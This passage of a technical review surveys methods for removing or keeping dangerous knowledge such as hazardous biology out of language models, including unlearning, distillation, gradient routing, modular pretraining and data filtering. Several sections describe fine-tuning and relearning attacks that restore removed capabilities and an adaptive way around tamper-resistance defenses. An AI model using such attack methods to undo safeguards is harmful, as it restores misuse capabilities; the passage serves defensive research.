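Fine-tuning may bring capabilities back because the methods in the table don't make a model behave enough like one that never learned them. If so, a model that matched that behavior perfectly should be hard to retrain. Lee and colleagues tested this with small models that they trained from scratch, so that they could also build a true oracle.

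In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, and an oracle model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same output probabilities as the oracle on both languages, until the difference was close to zero. They also trained a network with random initial weights to match the oracle in the same way. A second experiment used arithmetic, with the aim of keeping addition and subtraction while removing multiplication and division.

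Finally, they fine-tuned all three models on the unwanted skill at several strengths and recorded the fastest recovery for each. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the fresh network relearned it at about the oracle's speed. The arithmetic experiment gave the same result. The fresh network's slow relearning shows that copying an oracle's outputs doesn't in itself make a model easy to retrain, so the difference must come from the weights each model had when the copying began.

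A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose a skill's output is abx, where b detects the relevant input and a passes the result on. With a = b = 1, the model has the full skill. Unlearning could set a to 0 and leave b at 1, while a model that never learned the skill might have a = 0 and b = 0.1. Both output zero for every x, so no behavioral test can distinguish them. Suppose both are then trained on the example x = 1 with target 1, using the loss ½(ab − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient for a is (ab − 1)b, so the first step raises a by 0.1 in the unlearned model but by only 0.01 in the model that never learned the skill. The unlearned model reaches half of the full output in 6 steps, and the other model takes 31.

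A test of outputs can therefore show that unlearning has failed, but not that the capability is gone. This is true for models of any size. The size of the effect could be different in a large model that learned a little virology, because Lee and colleagues' models were tiny and half of the bilingual model's training data taught the unwanted skill.

### Distillation into a new network

Distillation means training a network to copy another's outputs, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues asked whether it would still work with an imperfectly unlearned model in place of the oracle. They applied gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU to a trained model, then distilled the result into a fresh network of the same size.

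The student networks took much longer to relearn the unwanted skill than their teachers, the unlearned models they copied, and some took almost as long as a model trained on filtered data. The training text can include the unwanted subject because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities rather than from the actual next words. A teacher that has unlearned Korean gives useless predictions for Korean text, so its student learns little Korean from them.

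How much distillation helps depends on how well the teacher was unlearned. In the arithmetic experiment, the maximum-entropy teacher kept 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and scored 1.3% on multiplication and division. The RMU teacher scored 62% and 6.8%, and distilling it gave a smaller improvement.

Training a whole new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It damages the unlearned model partially and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

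θ = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

Here θ_suppressed are the weights after ordinary unlearning, N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network, α between 0 and 1 sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. Setting α = 0 leaves the weights unchanged, while α = β = 1 replaces them entirely with noise. The researchers used α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 in many of their tests. A weight of 0.5 with a noise value of 0.2 then becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212, so most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights. Distillation continues until the model recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the skills to keep or has gone through the pretraining data once.

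Raising α made the models harder to retrain but also increased the compute needed to repair them. For language, robustness rose roughly in proportion to that compute, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, robustness improved meaningfully only when α was at least 0.55. The noise scale mattered much less than α, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work.

At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the compute. Filtering requires a decision about every document in the pretraining data, whereas UNDO needs labels for only about 0.01% of the data, which it uses for the initial unlearning, and distills on the rest unlabeled. UNDO saves compute only for a developer who already has a trained model. A developer planning a new model would have to run the original training as well as UNDO, which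 takes more compute than filtering the data and training once.

The evidence for realistic models is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters, and tested it on WMDP with seven kinds of relearning attack. UNDO made both maximum entropy and RMU more robust, but MMLU accuracy fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and retained skills. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, because they distilled on only 0.015% as much data as pretraining used. A company with the full data and more compute might do better, but nobody has yet shown this for a large model.

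### Damage to shared representations

Other researchers have tried to make unlearning last without using a new network. Sondej and Yang (2025) argue in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that ordinary unlearning mostly breaks representations that many facts share, so fine-tuning on related material repairs them and brings the forgotten facts back.

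They illustrate this with a small Llama model. Unlearning that the capital of France is Paris also made it unlearn that the capital of Spain is Madrid, about 84% as strongly. The reason lies in how training computes an update. For a layer h = Wx, the update is the gradient g at the layer's output multiplied by the input x:

ΔW = −ηgxᵀ

This changes the layer's output for another fact, with input x′, by −η(x·x′)g. Suppose the French fact has the input (2, 1, 0) and the Spanish fact has (2, 0, 1), where the first entry stands for what they share, such as being about capitals. The French input's dot product is 5 with itself and 4 with the Spanish input, so the output for the Spanish fact changes 80% as much as the output for the French one.

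CIR removes the shared part before computing the update. It collects inputs and gradients from the forget set and finds their average and their principal components, which are the directions along which they vary most. It then projects these common directions out of both x and g. In the example, the French input becomes (0, 1, 0). The update now affects the French fact with a strength of only 1, so unlearning takes more steps, but it no longer affects the Spanish fact. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the inputs and 36 from the gradients, plus the averages.

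The method also uses a new forget term, MLP breaking, which lowers the dot product between each MLP layer's new and original output until it reaches zero. Representation rerouting lowers the cosine similarity instead, which training can also reduce by adding a large vector in an unrelated direction. Adding such a vector doesn't lower the dot product. MLP breaking did less damage than representation rerouting for the same amount of unlearning.

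Sondej and Yang's main evidence for their explanation comes from 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. They recorded each model's WMDP accuracy when its loss on text to be retained had risen by 0.1%. Fine-tuning mostly reversed any unlearning after that point, but it never raised accuracy above the recorded level. When they let CIR continue until the loss had risen by 1%, accuracy after the attack hardly changed. The pattern fits their explanation, but they found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, and it may not hold for other methods.

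In Llama-3.1-8B, CIR reportedly lowered accuracy after an attack 80 times as much as the best alternative for biology and 30 times as much for cybersecurity. These ratios are so large mainly because the alternatives had almost no effect. When general loss could rise by no more than 0.1%, neither gradient difference nor representation rerouting lowered accuracy by more than one point. The limit was therefore raised to 3% for these two methods, but fine-tuning then reversed nearly all of their effect.

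CIR took less than three seconds of computing time per fact on one processor, but it needs a clean list of the facts to remove. Sondej and Yang worked with 144 biology questions and 203 cybersecurity questions, and had a language model write three short sentences for each. They expect that covering either field properly would take orders of magnitude more facts, which experts would have to compile and keep secret. They also say CIR is better suited to removing knowledge than tendencies. It relies on common representations being irrelevant to the target, but those behind a tendency such as deceptiveness may also be common.

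### Changes along dominant components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked more closely at which changes fine-tuning reverses. They computed the principal components of a model's MLP activations on forget text. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. All the unlearning methods they examined mainly changed the dominant components.

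For each component they then measured how much of the change an attack reversed. If h_o, h_u and h_r are the values of a component in the original, unlearned and relearned model, the recovery is

(h_u − h_r) / (h_u − h_o)

Suppose unlearning reduces a dominant component from 5 to 1 and the attack brings it back to 4.8. The attack has then recovered 3.8 of the 4 lost, or 95%. If a minor component falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and returns only to 0.14, its recovery is 10%. In the experiments, recovery often exceeded 90% for dominant components and was much lower for minor ones.

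Xiao and colleagues derived an approximate formula for this. After T steps of relearning, a component with variance σ² recovers by about 1 − exp(−cσ²T), where c is a constant. When a dominant component has recovered by 95%, one with a hundredth of the variance has recovered by only 3%, and it would need 100 times as many steps to reach 95%. The derivation treats the network as linear near its starting point, so the formula describes the general pattern, but actual recovery may differ.

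Xiao and colleagues' method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), projects the dominant components out of the activations before computing the forget term, so training has to change the minor ones. Sondej and Yang's CIR applies a similar projection to the updates, and the two methods can be combined. The two groups' explanations overlap, because the components that vary most across many texts are probably also the ones that many facts share. The main difference is that Sondej and Yang emphasize damage to other knowledge, while Xiao and colleagues emphasize how fast each direction recovers.

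The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy is the average probability, in percent, that the model assigns to the right answer. In the attack, the researchers trained the model on 80% of the unlearned facts and tested it on the other 20%. SAM is a rival method described below. The MMLU figures are for the models that unlearned cybersecurity.

| Method | MMLU | Cybersecurity, treated | Cybersecurity, attacked | Biology, treated | Biology, attacked |
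|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| MLP breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + SAM | 65.3 | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 31.4 |
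| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from CIR. Adding it to MLP breaking lowered accuracy after the attack by 19 points in cybersecurity and 29 in biology, and left MMLU almost unchanged. MCU without CIR lowered accuracy after the attack by only 1 to 4 points, while adding MCU to MLP breaking and CIR lowered accuracy by another 6 points in cybersecurity and 3 in biology. Adding CIR to RMU prevented most of the damage to MMLU, but the attack still brought back most of the knowledge.

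The treated models didn't all start from the same accuracy, which complicates comparisons. MLP breaking with CIR lowered cybersecurity accuracy to 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of the later rise was only a return to chance. Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared versions with nearly the same accuracy before the attack. MCU still reduced accuracy after the attack, from 38.9% to 32.6% in cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% in biology.

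Another check supports their explanation more directly. They repeated the experiment but projected out either components from the middle of the ranking or random directions. Cybersecurity accuracy after the attack was about 37%, no better than with CIR alone, compared with 31.6% when they removed the same number of dominant directions. So MCU's extra benefit depends on avoiding the dominant components, though it is smaller than CIR's.

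### Sharp minima

A third explanation concerns the shape of the loss around the unlearned model. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, ordinary NPO leaves the weights in a sharp minimum, a narrow valley in which a small step in any of several directions undoes the unlearning. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for a wider valley by minimizing

max L_f(θ + δ) + λL_r(θ)

where the maximum is over all small changes δ to the weights. TAR asks whether unlearning would survive a simulated attack, and SAM asks whether it would survive the worst small change of any kind, which is much cheaper to compute. The survey reports that NPO with SAM is as robust as TAR.

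Xiao and colleagues' experiments give SAM mixed support. Adding it to NPO made little difference in cybersecurity, where accuracy after the attack was 57.1% without SAM and 57.7% with it, but lowered accuracy in biology from 66.7% to 61.9%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that SAM is less reliable than MCU, but with SAM, MLP breaking and CIR combined, accuracy after the attack in cybersecurity was 28.5%, better than MCU's 31.6%. That model's loss on general text had risen by 0.5%, so Sondej and Yang's limit of 0.1% can't be a strict condition for lasting unlearning.

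### Whether the attacks were strong enough

A defense may seem to work only because the attack was too short or too weak. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at five attack strengths, stopping each run when accuracy on the WMDP biology questions passed 0.6. At the weakest setting, the model unlearned with TAR stayed at 0.31 to the end, while the models unlearned with other methods reached 0.44 to 0.61. At the stronger settings, nearly all the models, including the TAR one, reached about 0.6.

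The unmodified model initially scored only 0.48, so part of the rise to 0.6 came from new learning or practice with the test format rather than recovery. It is fairer to compare the number of steps that the treated and unmodified models needed. At the four stronger settings, TAR needed about three to seven times as many steps as the unmodified model, NPO with SAM two to six times and RMU one to two times. The defenses slowed the attacks, but only from a few dozen steps to a hundred or so, which is still a trivial amount of training. The slowdown also explains why TAR did so well in Che and colleagues' study, where every attack ended within 16 steps.

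Rosati and colleagues also developed a defense that leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes ordinary fine-tuning unstable. It stopped all their standard attacks. They then proved that an attacker who understands such a defense can restore normal training speed using resources that grow only in proportion to the size of the model. They conclude that this class of defenses protects against careless or accidental fine-tuning but not against a determined adversary. The speed of relearning is also an imperfect measure of what a model has lost. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this speed depends on how the weights represent the model's behavior as well as on the information in them.

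Rosati, Zeng and colleagues didn't test CIR. The teams that tested CIR and MCU used a different kind of attack, training the unlearned model on some facts and testing it on others. This is a good way to detect hidden knowledge, because a model can't learn the answer to one question from the answers to unrelated questions. But it doesn't show how hard it would be to reteach the missing facts, and a real attacker could simply train on documents that contain them. Xiao and colleagues' theory has the same limit. They argue that minor components resist even very long attacks because each fact depends on them differently, so training on related facts gives no consistent push in the right direction. Training on the target facts themselves would give a consistent push.

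Xiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who had the original model and trained the unlearned one to reproduce its activations. Against MLP breaking with CIR and MCU, this attack reached 28.7% in cybersecurity and 28.0% in biology, compared with 31.6% and 26.4% for the ordinary attack, so access to the original model made little difference. This attack is also unlikely, since someone who has the original model doesn't need to repair the unlearned copy.

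The tests also had only a few dozen questions per subject, because only a fifth of the facts were available for testing, so a difference of three or four points between two methods could easily be due to chance. Neither team compared its models with an oracle. Lee and colleagues did, and they attacked their models by training them directly on the unwanted skill at several strengths, but their clearest results come from models with about a hundredth as many parameters. Nobody has yet tested CIR or MCU against this kind of attack.

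## Controlling gradients during pretraining

Fine-tuning can restore unlearned capabilities cheaply because the weights once held them. During pretraining, a developer can instead try to keep the weights from acquiring a capability at all. Pretraining methods multiply the ordinary training step by a factor m when the text is about the unwanted subject:

w ← w − ηm∇L

Data filtering has the same effect as multiplying the gradients from the unwanted text by 0 for every weight. Gradient routing multiplies them by 1 for a small reserved group of weights and by 0 for the others. DETER, a method from November 2026, multiplies them by a negative number, so training on the text moves the weights in the opposite direction from usual.

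### Leaving the text out

Filtering is the usual benchmark because a filtered model has never trained on the removed text. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to extract technical terms from about 24,000 biology papers, then flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining data. The strict version of the filter discarded all the flagged documents. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and readmitted those it classified as harmless, which nearly halved the number discarded in that phase. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the training compute.

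The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the subject that had been filtered out. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models given safeguards after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid representation rerouting, but it didn't improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

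Filtering also seems to work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They then calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do as badly on medical text as each filtered model. For the largest model, this was about one-thirtieth of the filtered model's compute when they filtered whole documents, and one seven-thousandth when they filtered individual tokens.

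Token filtering is more precise than filtering whole documents because unwanted knowledge often appears in documents about something else. If an article on growing vegetables mentions salmonella, a token filter can target only the mention and leave the rest of the article in the training data. In one version, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model gets no training signal for predicting them. In the stronger version, a placeholder replaces them.

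Filtering resists relearning better than unlearning does, but the margin depends on the kind of filter. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model treated with RMU needed one-thirteenth as many fine-tuning tokens as the model with placeholders to return to the unfiltered model's medical loss, and two-thirds as many as the document-filtered model.

A model that knows nothing about a subject might be hard to train to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford found that after document filtering, the model learned to refuse ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused anything else. Their explanation is that it only has to tell unfamiliar tokens from familiar ones. But the model with placeholders was worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a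 developer couldn't easily train it to refuse one and discuss the other.

### Dependence on labels

A filter's effectiveness depends on the accuracy of its labels. According to Shilov and colleagues, the hazardous-biology classifier that O'Brien and colleagues built finds 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are unwanted. A developer can raise the threshold to keep more harmless documents, but the classifier then misses more hazardous ones. Shilov and colleagues expect missed documents to matter more as models grow, because larger models learn more from each example.

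Rathi and Radford are less worried, because they found that even a poor classifier can work well if the developer sets it to remove text liberally and trains with enough compute. Removing text this way also discards more useful text.

### Information supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt contained the answer. A language model wrote the 1,000 multiple-choice test questions from the abstracts of research papers. An expert should be able to answer them without the abstract, while a layperson should find them hard without it and trivial with it. The filtered models lacked the facts, but they could still read and had learned enough general biology to follow the abstracts.

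Gradient routing has the same limit, and Shilov and colleagues expect their models to behave like filtered ones in this respect. An agent that can search the web may find the missing text by itself. But as O'Brien and colleagues note, a person with the same search tool could read the page directly, so the model may add little. The model would add more if it could combine many pages into a working plan, an ability that a multiple-choice test doesn't measure.

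Representation rerouting made it harder for the models to use the abstract, so it complements filtering. However, when the researchers fine-tuned the models first and then supplied the abstract, every combination of defenses failed. Filtering therefore removes knowledge from the model, but someone who holds the weights can still get the model to use knowledge from elsewhere. A company that keeps its weights private could benefit from this by training one filtered model and giving only vetted users access to a database of the missing material.

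### Sending updates to reserved weights

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to keep the unwanted text in training but control where the model learns from it. They changed backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients. Backpropagation starts at the loss and works backward. For any value v inside the network, it adds up the effects that v has on the loss through each later value u. Gradient routing multiplies every term of this sum by a weight α:

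∂L/∂v = Σ α (∂L/∂u)(∂u/∂v)

If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. An α of 0 blocks the training signal along that path. The developer can choose α separately for each document or even each token. The forward pass doesn't change, so the whole network still helps predict the text, even if training on that text updates only a small part of it.

A layer with two neurons shows the effect. Neuron 1 is for general use and neuron 2 is reserved. For an input x, their activations are h₁ = b₁x and h₂ = b₂x, and the layer's output is

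y = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂

Suppose that all four weights and x are 1, and that a text on the unwanted subject has the target 3. The output is 2, which is 1 too low. With the loss ½(y − 3)² and a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary training raises all four weights to 1.1. Setting α to 0 at h₁ keeps b₁ at 1, but a₁ still rises to 1.1 because its gradient doesn't pass through h₁. If the developer then deletes neuron 2, the output is 1.1 instead of the 1 it would have been without this training step, so the general neuron has retained a little of what the model learned from the text.

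The developer adds extra neurons to some layers, trains the model from scratch while routing gradients from the unwanted text to those neurons, and deletes them after training. After the deletion, Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned the model briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

The test used a model with 28 million parameters and a collection of children's stories. The unwanted fifth of the stories mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When the labels covered all of these stories, the model trained on filtered data resisted relearning best. When the labels missed some, routing did better than filtering, both before and after an attack with 64 stories. Routing also worsened performance on the other stories, and the effect grew with the amount of text routed.

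One experiment on a model with 0.7 billion parameters routed the gradients from just 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on hazardous biology papers by 1.69 and on ordinary web text by even more, 1.94. A short round of fine-tuning on web text repaired most of the general damage. After further training on two biology papers, the loss was still 0.18 higher than originally on biology and 0.03 higher on web text. The larger remaining increase on biology shows that routing had concentrated some knowledge of the subject in the reserved neurons, but retraining on only two papers is a very weak attack.

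### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It runs backpropagation normally and then sets the gradients of all general weights to zero. In the example, both a₁ and b₁ stay at 1, so nothing leaks from labeled text into the general neuron. SGTM also avoids distorting the gradients of the other weights, which the earlier method did by keeping the training signal from passing back through the blocked neurons.

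SGTM sorts the training data into three groups and treats each differently.

| Training text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as unwanted | On | Reserved only |
| Labeled as harmless | Set to zero | General only |
| Unlabeled | On | All |

Setting the reserved weights to zero on harmless text teaches the model to work without them, as it must after the final ablation. The reserved weights are a small part of the network. In the Wikipedia experiments, each block had one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 MLP neurons reserved.

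### Absorption

If the labels were perfect, a developer could leave the unwanted text out of the training data. Routing is mainly useful because it also affects unwanted text that the labels miss, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on labeled text creates features in the reserved weights that also help predict similar unlabeled text. This reduces the prediction error on the unlabeled text, so the general weights have less to learn from it.

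In the two-neuron example, suppose labeled text has raised a₂ and b₂ to 1.3 while the general weights are still 1. The output is now 1 + 1.69 = 2.69, which is 0.31 below the target. An unlabeled text with the same input and target raises each general weight by 0.031, compared with 0.1 before, and each reserved weight by 0.040. The general weights still learn from the unlabeled text, but much less than they would have without the reserved neuron.

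Absorption can spread to related words. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single entry of the residual stream, but that entry also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. This helps when the labels are too narrow, but it could also remove related knowledge that the developer wants to keep.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabeled text still teaches the model the unwanted skill. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted skill, and hid the labels of 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so only about 0.7% of the unlabeled text had a lasting effect. If they had only filtered out the labeled Spanish, all of the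 unlabeled text would have had one. The share was lower in larger models, but they tested none larger than this one.

The researchers also measured the gradients when they fed the trained model Spanish text without masking. The reserved weights received much stronger updates, relative to their size, than the general weights. English text showed the opposite pattern. But the general weights received updates of similar strength from both languages, which is surprising given how little leakage there was. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

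### The Wikipedia test

The Wikipedia experiment was a more realistic test. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens. They took the labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so the labeling errors were real. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

The table shows how many fine-tuning steps each model needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss on biology. The fine-tuning data was half biology and half other text, with 260,000 tokens of biology in each step. The compute penalty is the share of its training compute that an unfiltered model could do without and still match the treated model's loss.

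| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | – | – |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 38% | 5–6% |

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because the researchers replaced the filtered text with more general text, keeping the number of training steps the same. SGTM uses part of its compute to learn biology that it later removes. SGTM did better on related subjects than the strict filter, which discards them. SGTM also left the model with a higher loss on biology than either filter did, because the weak filter misses biology in medical and chemical articles.

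To compare models of equal general ability, the researchers also attacked filtered models from earlier in training, when their general loss matched SGTM's. The SGTM model needed about as many steps to relearn biology as the matching weak-filter model. The SGTM model's biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that part of the knowledge was only hidden, but most of the knowledge came back as slowly as in a model that had never trained on biology articles.

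Whether SGTM beats filtering depends on how completely the data is labeled. In the bilingual experiments, SGTM left less Spanish in the model than filtering did whenever some of the Spanish text was unlabeled, and its advantage was largest when 40 to 80% of that text was labeled. With perfect labels, filtering did just as well and used less compute.

In principle, one SGTM training run produces two models, a full version for trusted users and a safe version without the reserved weights. But in the main Wikipedia experiment, the full version also performed poorly on biology, with a compute penalty of 85%. Loosening the masks reduced this penalty to 30%, but the safe version then retained more biology knowledge. Its penalty was 88%, compared with 95% for filtering.

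### Modules that can stay or go

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method for producing such versions on purpose. Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM) gives each unwanted subject its own small module alongside every MLP layer. The layer's output is the sum

h_out = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

Here E₁ is the core MLP, which is always on, and the other E's are the modules. Each m is 1 or 0 and switches one module on or off, so one training run with four modules yields 16 versions of the model.

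When the training text is about virology, for example, the core and the virology module are both active. The module learns from every batch of this text, while the core learns from only some of them (half, in the main experiment with real data). Training the core on more of these batches makes the full model better at the subject but leaves more knowledge of it in the core after the module is removed. On general text, the training program sometimes switches on a random module so that the core learns to work both with and without the modules.

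Results are given as compute ratios. A ratio of 0.5 means the model does as well as an ordinary model halfway through training, and a ratio of 1 means it does as well as a fully trained one. In the first test, the researchers trained models with about 26 million parameters on children's stories and set aside four of 48 topics. They compared GRAM with separate filtered models, with a single model that was trained on filtered data and later given a LoRA adapter for each topic, and with maximum-entropy unlearning. The last column shows how well each model does after fine-tuning on 128 text samples from each missing topic.

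| Method | General topics | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matched filtering in every column. Even filtering left a ratio of 0.78 on removed topics, presumably because a model trained without stories about aliens can still predict most of the words in one. The LoRA models scored lowest on the removed topics, but this was partly because they were worse at stories in general.

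The second test used models with 800 million parameters and a training set of 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. GRAM, filtering and LoRA adapters again had similar ratios on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects. An attack with about half a million tokens per subject, about 1.3% of the amount in the training set, mostly reversed the maximum-entropy unlearning but recovered much less from the other three. The attack was limited, and the researchers expect a larger one to restore part of the capability even in filtered models.

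LoRA adapters are simpler than GRAM and did about as well, so a developer with good labels may not need GRAM. But GRAM still worked when all four modules were on, while using several adapters at once made the model worse at every subject. GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. When the researchers hid half of the labels from models with 400 million parameters, the ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. On general text, GRAM's ratio was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. However, the researchers hid the labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, which may be harder for a module to absorb. They list such errors as an open question.

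The third test covered seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At every size, GRAM's results on general and removed text stayed close to those of filtering, and the gap to the ordinary model on removed subjects widened with size. The researchers trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes, and at 5 billion parameters they switched to a different way of combining gradients, which they think inflated GRAM's score on retained virology. As Roland and colleagues point out, larger models still predict text on the removed subjects better than smaller ones do. For misuse, that absolute performance matters more than the gap to an ordinary model of the same size.

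Anthropic writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any production model and is "not sure it ever will be". Nobody has shown how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions without mixing the modules' knowledge back into the core. Anyone who has the complete model, including someone who steals it, can also switch on all the modules, so a developer has to delete them before releasing the weights.

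### Training against the unwanted text

Filtering and routing aim for a model that resembles one that never saw the unwanted text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make a model that is even harder to teach the unwanted material than one that never saw it. They removed the most medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens, from a collection of educational web pages. They then trained the model normally on the rest, but after every 50 steps they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, using a learning rate three to five times as high as normal for that step.

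Gradient ascent usually damages a finished model, as the experiments on unlearning showed. During pretraining, the ordinary training steps between ascent steps repair much of the general damage. Timing also greatly affects how hard it is to relearn the removed knowledge. In a model with 521 million parameters, relearning medicine after gradient ascent during pretraining took 13.5 times as much fine-tuning as after filtering alone. When gradient ascent on the same documents came after pretraining, relearning took only 1.06 times as much.

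The effect of the ascent steps also depends on the optimizer, which keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to adjust each new step. In a small model, the loss on biology rose by 25.6 when the ordinary steps and the ascent steps shared these averages, compared with 0.57 when each had its own. Sharing them also raised the loss on medical text much more, but nearly all of that extra increase disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. Separate averages take 33 to 50% more memory, while the ascent steps add only about 2% to the compute.

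The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers from PubMed each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed papers.

| Parameters | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

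RMU seems to beat filtering here, although it did far worse in the Wikipedia test, because the two experiments applied it to different models. Shilov and colleagues compared a filtered model with an RMU model that had already learned biology, so fine-tuning only had to recover that knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that they had already filtered, so fine-tuning had to undo the scrambled activations and also teach the model what filtering had kept out. In the largest model, RMU added only 0.05 million tokens to the 0.10 million that filtering alone required. Both experiments therefore suggest that RMU adds a little protection on top of filtering but can't replace it.

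DETER's advantage over filtering grew from a factor of 3 in the smallest model to 20 in the largest. But 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning is still very little: about 51 steps, or 0.010% of the model's pretraining tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used almost 150 times as many tokens in their attack.

The numbers are so small partly because the filtered models started close to the target. At 1.03 billion parameters, the filtered model's loss on PubMed was 0.21 above the unfiltered model's, while DETER's was 8.04 above. The unfiltered model had trained on web pages, so some of the remaining gap may reflect the style of research papers, which any model can pick up quickly. In the Wikipedia test, the attack used the same kind of text as pretraining, so learning a new style could not have helped in this way.

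DETER also doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between suppression and removal. Its models need more training to learn medicine than filtered models do, so they must contain something that makes medicine harder to learn. Glarou and Jaggi don't know what it is. They tuned the attacker's learning rate carefully but didn't try every kind of attack, and someone who understood the obstacle might find an easier way around it. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to go beyond filtering, by adding deliberately false biology to the training data, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

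### Loss, scale and entangled knowledge

Except for the work on filtering, these experiments measure capability almost entirely by the loss on text. Models this small would score close to chance on many exams, which would hide the differences between methods. Shilov and colleagues checked that the higher loss on biology came from many tokens rather than a few extreme ones. But a model can learn to predict text on a subject without learning to answer questions about it. When Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model with 521 million parameters caught up with the unfiltered model on PubMed papers, its loss on the correct answers to medical questions was still 1.54 higher, compared with 1.37 higher before the fine-tuning attack. DETER also kept some of its advantage by this measure, with a difference of 2.32 at the same point, even though it had received 13 times as much fine-tuning.

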